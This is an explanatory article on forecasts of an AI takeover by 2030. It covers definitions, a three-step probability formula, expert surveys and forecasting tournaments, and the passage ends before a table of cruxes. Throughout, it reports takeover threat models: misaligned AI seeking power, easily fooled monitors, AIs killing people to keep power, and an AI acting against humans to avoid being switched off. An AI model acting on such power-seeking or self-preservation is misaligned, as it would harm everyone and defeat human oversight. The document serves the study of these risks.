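# The probability of an AI takeover by 2030: the forecasts and the reasoning behind them

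## What an AI takeover is and how its probability is stated

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems pursuing their own goals gain decisive power over human affairs, and people can no longer stop or overrule them. The worry dates from the early days of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Forecasters now put probabilities and dates on it, often using 2030 as the deadline. Their estimates for the years up to about 2030 range from one in a million to roughly one in two. The low figure is the typical answer of skilled generalist forecasters in one tournament, who were asked about human extinction caused by AI. The high figure is a prominent researcher's estimate for a takeover if companies build AI as fast as they can. Much of the apparent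 disagreement in this field arises because forecasts, like these two, concern different events under different conditions.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, defined an AI takeover in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. In a takeover, as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026), AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth in the way humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would have no more effect than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

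Under this definition, whether a takeover has happened depends on who holds power. A takeover could happen without anyone dying, although Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He regards a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone survives. The machines need not be conscious or hate anyone.

Official documents tend to use the term "loss of control" instead. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition is a little looser than Christiano's, because it might include a self-copying program that nobody could delete, even if that program didn't govern anything.

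### Events that resemble a takeover

People could also lose their influence without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that existing trends and incentives could erode human influence over society's main systems, even without a single leap in AI capabilities or an openly hostile AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts this as a form of loss of control, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The *International AI Safety Report* calls it "passive" loss of control and treats it separately.

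Human disempowerment is a broader term than takeover. It means that humanity loses control over its future, suddenly or gradually, whether or not people die. Every takeover is a disempowerment, so a person's forecast of disempowerment should be at least as high as their forecast of takeover by the same date. Gradual disempowerment is hard to forecast by a given date because the people living through it might never agree on when it happened. It also requires AI to keep advancing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual disempowerment, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

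A general who uses AI to seize a government may leave everyone else as powerless as an AI takeover would, but a person is in charge afterwards. Qureshi, summarising an interview on the concentration of power, describes how a small elite could gain de facto control over world politics and economics through an AI-enabled military coup or through slower changes such as rising inequality. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, excludes such cases in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He calls AIs misaligned if they act egregiously against their developers' intentions and no other human group controls them. He also excludes power gained from people through deals the AIs largely honoured.

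The distinction is less clear when someone deliberately releases an AI from human control, which both the Singapore document and the *International AI Safety Report* treat as a serious possibility. These cases are best classified by who ends up in control. If the AI does, and no human controls it, the result is a takeover even though a person started it.

Global catastrophe and extinction are measured by how many people die. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a tournament that defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Perhaps nothing in recorded history meets even the definition of catastrophe, since Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. A terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen could cause a catastrophe without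 an AI takeover, and a takeover that killed no one would not count as a catastrophe or an extinction.

Some forecasts use alarming words for much milder events. On Manifold, a site where people bet mostly play money on future events, one thinly traded market gave a 34% chance of "administrative disempowerment" before 2030. Under the rules of that market, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, the event would count as having happened if AI systems shut 1% of one country's people out of a non-trivial part of their savings for a year. An overly strict fraud filter at a few large banks might be enough. The 34% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a takeover. The question came from a study of early indicators of AI catastrophe, where it made sense to ask about a mild event.

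### Why one person's takeover and extinction forecasts differ

In his notes, for example, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive, and literal extinction is about 25% likely. The second figure is roughly the sum of his estimates of the chance of extinction from three causes. The AIs might kill people to win or keep power (about 5%), they might actively want humans dead (another 4%), or their industrial expansion might wreck the planet as a by-product (15%).

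The last figure would be far higher if keeping humans alive took the AIs much time or many resources. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very faint preference for human survival might be enough. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would care at least that much. A commenter on the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%, which would mean that most takeovers end in extinction.

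Suppose someone accepts Greenblatt's guesses and thinks a takeover by 2030 is 20% likely. Their probability that a takeover happens by 2030 and leads to extinction is a quarter of that, or 5%. Their probability of extinction *by 2030* is lower still, because Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after the takeover. The same person could therefore consistently forecast a 20% chance of takeover by 2030 and a 1% chance of extinction by then.

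### Multiplying three chances

Any estimate of the probability of takeover depends on how capable AI is expected to become. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though studies define the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at almost everything. The takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it, and a rapid takeoff lasts months or a few years. It might be rapid because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. It is uncertain whether this loop would overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Christiano acknowledges this uncertainty in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), but he takes the possibility seriously enough to have joined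 the board because of it.

Capability alone is not a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report* names three things that must all be present for loss of control: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. With a small adjustment this becomes a formula:

P(takeover by 2030) = P(C) × P(S | C) × P(W | C and S)

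C means that sufficiently capable AI exists in time, S means that this AI seeks power against human wishes, and W means that it succeeds. The vertical bar means "given", so P(S | C) is the probability that the AI seeks power, given that it is sufficiently capable and exists in time. How the AI is deployed mostly affects W. An AI with access to cloud computing and permission to spend money has more opportunities to take power than a customer-service chatbot, and so does an AI whose monitors are easy to fool.

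A sceptic who gives these three steps probabilities of 10%, 5% and 10% gets 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. A pessimist who gives them 70%, 60% and 60% gets 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about one in four. The pessimist's probabilities are 7, 12 and 6 times the sceptic's, so the result is 504 times as large, even though neither is certain about any step. Someone who gives every step 1% gets one in a million.

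The numbers here are invented, but experts do disagree in this way. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes their disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will be inclined to behave, and where people will deploy them.

The formula is easy to misuse. The second and third chances have to be conditional on the earlier steps, so estimating them means imagining a world where very capable AI exists by 2030. Progress in that world has been fast and safety researchers have had little time, so the chance of dangerous goals may be higher than it would be for AI that arrived in 2050. The deadline also applies to the whole chain, so an AI that first becomes capable enough in November 2030 has only a few weeks to win. If there are many such systems, from several developers, S and W have to cover the chance that any of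 them tries and that any attempt succeeds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has split the chain into more steps, but the same cautions apply.

The inputs are still subjective, because the next four years will happen only once and nobody can observe how often they would end in a takeover. Christiano describes his figures as "a way of stating my subjective beliefs" and says they don't come from a model that produces precise or stable estimates.

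### Forecasts with an "if" attached

An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including what governments and companies might do to prevent the event. A conditional forecast assumes that some of these factors turn out a particular way. The most common condition in this debate is that developers do not slow down.

Christiano has given both unconditional and conditional probabilities. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of takeover over the following year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. His "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year was also conditional on there being no slowdown. Constantin notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

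An unconditional forecast is the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition. Suppose a forecaster thinks a takeover by 2030 is 50% likely without a slowdown and 10% likely with one. If a slowdown is 50% likely, the unconditional forecast is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. If a slowdown is 80% likely, it is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on both conditional forecasts and still publish different unconditional ones, because they disagree about how likely a slowdown is.

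People who repeat a forecast tend to leave out its conditions and dates. The one-in-two figure comes from Christiano's Toronto lecture, where he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if the world tried to develop AI "along the most rapid trajectory". Wells gives the period as three years. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, quotes the condition in full but introduces the coin toss as the odds "over the next year or so".

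Another drawback of conditional forecasts is that they may never be tested. The forecasting site Metaculus lets users predict one event on the assumption that another does or does not happen. According to its *FAQ*, the site annuls the forecast if the assumption turns out to be false. If developers slow down, nobody will learn whether the coin-flip estimate was good.

### Deadlines and yearly risks

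"Before 2030" and "by the end of 2030" differ by a year. Under Metaculus's rules, "before 2030" means before midnight, Universal Time, on 1 January 2030, so an event in March 2030 would not count. "By 2030" is ambiguous, and Metaculus advises question writers to use "before" where they can. The Manifold question uses "before 2030" in its title and "by 2030" in its criteria. From the start of 2027, the earlier deadline is three years away and the later one is four.

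A forecast for 2030 also depends on which event has to happen by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several timelines that people conflate, including the time until an AI has some particular ability, the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the time until AIs are visibly in charge. The point of no return could come well before anyone notices it, so a forecaster who counts that moment will give a higher probability for 2030 than one who counts only visible AI control.

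Other forecasts cover a period that begins with an event rather than on a calendar date. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out Christiano's estimates from 2023, which include a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years after AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete is built. Deriving a probability for 2030 from this estimate also requires a forecast of when such AI will arrive.

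Many people find it easier to think about risk one year at a time. If the risk is p in every year, the chance of at least one takeover in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The part in brackets is the chance of getting through one year without a takeover, and raising it to the power n gives the chance of getting through n years. At 10% a year for four years, that chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, which leaves a cumulative risk of 34%. Over three years, the cumulative risk is 27%. Adding the four annual risks would give 40%, which is too high because a later year's risk counts only if no takeover has happened yet.

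The yearly risk of an AI takeover grows as AI becomes more capable, so a constant rate is a poor assumption. AI that cannot overpower anyone poses almost no risk of takeover, however bad its goals. Christiano's estimates imply a rising yearly risk. In September 2026 he put the risk of losing control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. A steady 4% a year would come to only 11.5% after three years, so his estimates imply an average of close to 6% a year in the second and third years.

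The choice of deadline matters much more when the yearly risk is rising. Suppose the risk is 2% in 2027, 5% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 20% in 2030. The total risk by the end of 2030 is 33%, almost the same as with a flat 10% a year. But the total before 2030 is only 16%, against 27% in the flat case. About half of the risk falls in 2030, and a forecast that ends on 31 December 2029 excludes it.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk, by contrast, lowers the total risk over several years. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a true risk of 20% a year and a true risk of zero. The first year's risk is 10%, but the total over four years is about 30%, rather than the 34% that a constant 10% a year would give. The total is lower because each year without a takeover is some evidence that the true risk is zero. The strength of that evidence depends on whether that year's AI could have taken over if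 it had tried.

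## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

In the best-known surveys, AI experts estimated the probability of events related to an AI takeover, such as human extinction or losses of $100 billion, but not of a takeover by 2030. The questions usually had a much later deadline or none at all. The answers also depend on how the question is worded and which experts receive it.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

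In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The group invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 in one of six leading AI conferences or journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Of the roughly 18,500 people who received invitations, 2,778 (15%) responded.

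Three random groups of respondents each answered a different question about the worst outcomes. The first group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second group gave a median of 10% that such an outcome would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The third group answered the first question limited to the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. The means were much higher, between 14% and 19%, because a minority gave very high answers.

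The second question comes closest to an AI takeover, but it has no deadline and combines deaths with loss of power. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction.

Some other questions are relevant to individual steps towards a takeover. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance that this would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median respondent put the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions at 10% within two years of that point and 60% within thirty. Most researchers therefore did not expect a rapid takeoff, though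 few ruled it out. Respondents also rated how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent rated below even odds.

These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the new results as "coming soon". Researchers writing in the spring of 2026 were still using the 2023 figures.

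### How wording changes the answers

Some respondents forecast the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. The respondents asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

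A smaller change in wording doubled the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence. Half of the respondents named the year by which they thought it would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues added an estimate with a median of 19 years, based on how far respondents thought their own fields had already come towards human-level performance. Anyone who uses the survey to estimate whether sufficiently capable AI will exist by 2030 has to choose between these figures, and the survey results don't show which is the most accurate.

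The extinction questions have a similar problem. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so AI cannot be more likely to cause them that way than to cause them at all. Yet the question about loss of control received a higher median and mean. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should have given more consistent answers. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

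Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect among college graduates in 2023. They showed some of them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's probabilities of extinction from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean something so small, since a person who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but it doesn't show that respondents thought carefully about the difference between 5% and, say, 0.5%.

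### Who answers

The AI Impacts survey had a 15% response rate, so it could have attracted mainly people who were already worried about AI. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering $50 for taking part and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. The strongest evidence against this bias comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, so committed safety advocates cannot explain that figure.

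Some bias probably remains, but its direction is uncertain. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who responded gave a higher median, 10%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which might make the surveys' dates for advanced AI too early.

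How respondents are chosen can change the result far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, but they also answered more than two years later, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and saw a question with an added remark about AI development being "unimpeded".

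### The safety leaders' survey of February 2026

People who work on catastrophic risks gave answers between these two. In February 2026, participants in the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

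The question did not mention AI, and one participant attributed most of their probability of extinction to other consequences of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Participants also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

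The participants expected AGI much sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected high-level machine intelligence. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates were a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. About a fifth of the participants gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had covered only computer work.

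Critics objected to how the organisers chose participants. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, given them memos by prominent supporters of those ideas, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. This critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. One organiser replied that a meeting about existential risk will naturally attract people who worry about it, and that many participants had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. Participants' votes had also decided which memos became prominent.

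The reply makes it less likely that the reading material shaped the answers, but it doesn't remove the effect of the invitations. That effect also applies to the dates, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 has less reason to make a career of AI safety. The median is best understood as the view of one influential community. Some of its members hold stronger views about takeover itself. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, put the chance within ten years at about 35%.

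### Why a forecast for 2100 cannot be divided by years

Turning the 25% figure into a forecast for 2030 requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. When the participants answered, about 74 years remained before 2100, and about five of those fall before the end of 2030. Dividing the 25% evenly over the 74 years gives 1.7% for those five. Assuming a constant yearly risk gives nearly the same result, 1.9%.

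Both calculations assume that the risk is the same in 2027 as in 2077. Few participants can have believed this, since they expected the AI they worry about to arrive in the 2030s. Their view of the risk by 2030 depends on when they expect AGI and how soon afterwards they expect things to go wrong.

Suppose three people each put the probability of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. They all think that AGI is the only source of this risk, is certain to arrive before 2100, and has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

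- The first thinks that any takeover would happen within weeks of AGI, and that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. This person's probability for 2030 is roughly 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%.
- The second also expects a takeover within weeks, but thinks AGI is three times as dangerous if it arrives by 2030, because safety researchers will have had less time. The risk is then 50% for early AGI and about 17% for later AGI, which still averages 25% overall. The probability for 2030 is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%.
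- The third thinks people would lose control gradually, over at least a decade after AGI. This person's probability for 2030 is close to zero.

The published survey results cannot show how many participants resemble each of these people. Participants who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between date and risk was weak (−0.25).

### The MIT study with a 2030 deadline

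For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech consulted 272 experts from 37 countries. The study asked about the years up to 2030, but its main figures concern disasters much smaller than an AI takeover.

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for prominent people to sway the group, and reading each other's reasons helps clear up misunderstandings about the questions. But experts may also move towards the majority without becoming more accurate. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

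The experts each assessed up to 24 kinds of risk, choosing only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the following five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

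Two of the risks are relevant to a takeover. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose abilities, such as deception, cyber-attack or copying themselves, could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or malfunction. On average, the experts gave this risk a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, and 12% with mitigations. "AI misalignment" covers systems that act against human goals or values, including systems that seek power. The average estimate for this risk was 8 percentage points lower with mitigations, falling from about 17% to 9%.

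"Catastrophic" has a broad meaning here. It covers any outcome that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, infrastructure, democracy or privacy. A faulty trading system that lost more than $100 billion would count, even if its owners could still switch it off. Environmental harm, such as the effects of data centres' energy use, received 12% with mitigations, the same as dangerous capabilities.

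Saeri and colleagues did not ask what share of the catastrophes would be takeovers, so their figures do not give a probability of takeover. The 17% for misalignment would imply a takeover risk of almost 6% by 2030 if one in three of those catastrophes were takeovers, and about 0.3% if one in fifty were. They note that forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The probabilities for the 24 risks also cannot be added up, because a single disaster could belong to several of them.

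The choice of experts may have raised the figures too. Some volunteered through a public form, and all rated only their own areas of expertise, which are likely to be the ones that worry them most. The published figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise. In the AI Impacts survey, one set of answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%.

### Why the experts disagree

The MIT panel disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. In their comments on misalignment, some experts argued that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects the human values in its training. Others thought a disaster was unlikely but could unfold very quickly if it began.

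Severin Field found a similar division in a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* One camp saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. The camps also differed in how well they knew the arguments about safety, and the least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with them. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI has reasons to protect itself and acquire resources because these help with almost any goal.

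In the AI Impacts data, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Knowing the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to study them, and people who find the basic premise implausible may never start. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate cause from effect.

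Surveys are good evidence that AI researchers disagree widely about the size of the danger but do not generally dismiss it. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction.

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, but nobody can check this for a takeover that has not happened. The forecast dates for advanced AI have also been unstable. Grace and colleagues report that the year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Such a large shift in little more than a year makes these dates weak evidence about whether sufficiently capable AI will exist by 2030. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment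 was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but this stability does not show that the estimate is accurate.

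## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

Most surveys pay people the same regardless of how carefully they answer, whereas forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. Tournament participants also explain their forecasts in writing, and researchers can later compare the recorded forecasts with events. In standing panels, researchers survey the same people every month or so to see how their opinions change. These methods have produced the best-known low estimates of an AI disaster by 2030, nearly all at or below 1%, but the estimates are for mass death or extinction rather than a takeover.

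### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a year or two. The other 89 were experts in fields related to catastrophic risk, and about 30 of them made forecasts as AI experts.

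Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning before settling their answers. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and prizes for good written arguments, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the participants, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the closest guesses earned the highest scores. The hope is that people who weigh evidence well can also predict what other careful people will conclude. High scorers seem to be more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The superforecasters beat the experts at this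 task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other.

These were the median forecasts for AI causing a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) or extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors).

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
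| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' one-in-a-million estimate of extinction from AI by 2030 was largely a judgement about timing. Their estimate for 2050 was 300 times higher. They thought natural causes, such as an asteroid, were four times as likely as AI to wipe out humanity by 2030, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2100.

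The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be, as well as when it would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

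### The arguments for low and high numbers

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The teams mixed superforecasters with experts, so the summaries show what low and high forecasters argued, which corresponds only roughly to what superforecasters and experts argued. Most of the superforecasters were among the low forecasters.

Some forecasters who gave low probabilities doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. They thought AGI would need new breakthroughs, not just larger models, and they expected governments and criminals to attack AI systems and set the technology back. They also noted that enthusiasts' past predictions of AGI had been too early. Forecasters who gave higher probabilities replied that recent progress had been faster than many experts predicted, and that an AI able to do its own research might improve itself very quickly.

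Perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 belong to tribes with no need of the outside world, twice the number the tournament's definition of survival requires. Another team compared people in remote places to raccoons, which humans have never tried to exterminate because they pose no threat. An AI that tried to seize chip factories and mines would also have to get past the armed forces of several nuclear powers.

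Forecasters who gave high probabilities answered that an AI could kill everyone without tracking down each person. It might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, cool the planet to suit its computers, or invent weapons that nobody has thought of. They also argued that an AI that expected people to switch it off would have a reason to act against them first.

The teams also disagreed about how people would behave. Forecasters who gave low probabilities expected governments to regulate AI and operators to keep it out of critical systems, because the danger would be obvious. Those who gave high probabilities expected people to hand those systems over to AI because it would run them more efficiently. They also argued that a single careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster.

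The argument about remote survivors is a good reason for a low probability of extinction, but it has almost no bearing on a takeover, because an AI could control every government and army without killing people in remote places such as the Sahara. The arguments about timing, regulation and military resistance do apply to a takeover, since an AI would have to exist, gain access to important systems and overcome whoever resisted. A superforecaster who relied mainly on the difficulty of killing everyone could therefore put the probability of extinction at one in a million and that of a takeover much higher. The tournament's AI risk questions did not cover the probability of a takeover.

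### How the first forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. The typical superforecaster had expected the first AI gold medal in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030.

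AI systems also did better than most participants expected on three standard tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. On average across these tests and the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological change in general. The typical superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the typical expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

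Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change is little help in forecasting a first takeover, because that prediction would be right every year until a takeover happened.

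The organisers had hoped that early results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but they found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

The errors on AI still matter for the 2030 figures because they affect the first step of any takeover forecast, the chance that sufficiently capable AI exists in time. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. For a rough calculation, if we assume that only AGI could cause a catastrophe and that Bostrom's verdict would be correct, the superforecasters' 0.01% for catastrophe by 2030 implies a 1% chance of catastrophe given AGI (0.01% ÷ 1%). The experts' 0.35% implies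 about 4%.

On these assumptions, the experts' forecast was 35 times the superforecasters', mainly because the experts thought AGI by 2030 was nine times as likely. A superforecaster who now raised the chance of AGI by 2030 to 30%, but kept the 1% chance that it would then lead to catastrophe, would arrive at 0.3%, which is 30 times the original forecast but still small. The calculation is rough, because it pairs medians that may come from different people and leaves out AI short of AGI, which might also help cause a catastrophe, for example by making nuclear war more likely. It still shows that poor forecasts of AI progress could have made the 2022 figures far too low, but that correcting them need not imply a risk of tens of per cent.

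### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

The tournament rewarded participants for persuading each other, but few changed their minds. Readers and participants wondered whether the two sides had engaged with each other. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant described a team of about a dozen people, mostly using anonymous usernames, who often took more than a week to reply. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, but only 9% of the superforecasters had. The experts may therefore have been unusually worried, while some superforecasters may have been hearing the arguments for the first time.

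The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the advice of staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

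The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median forecast among sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median among concerned participants fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them saying they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the six had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover. Under the study's definition, AI systems could rule over billions of living people without causing an existential catastrophe, so that person's lower forecast does not mean they thought takeover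 was less likely.

Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that these ways of reasoning partly follow from the positions themselves, since anyone predicting a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the failure of the concerned group's argument to persuade people chosen for good predictions is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

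### The cruxes due by 2030

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives the median forecasts for six of them. The "risk if yes" columns show the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 that each group would give if the event happened. The groups' starting figures were 25% and 0.1%.

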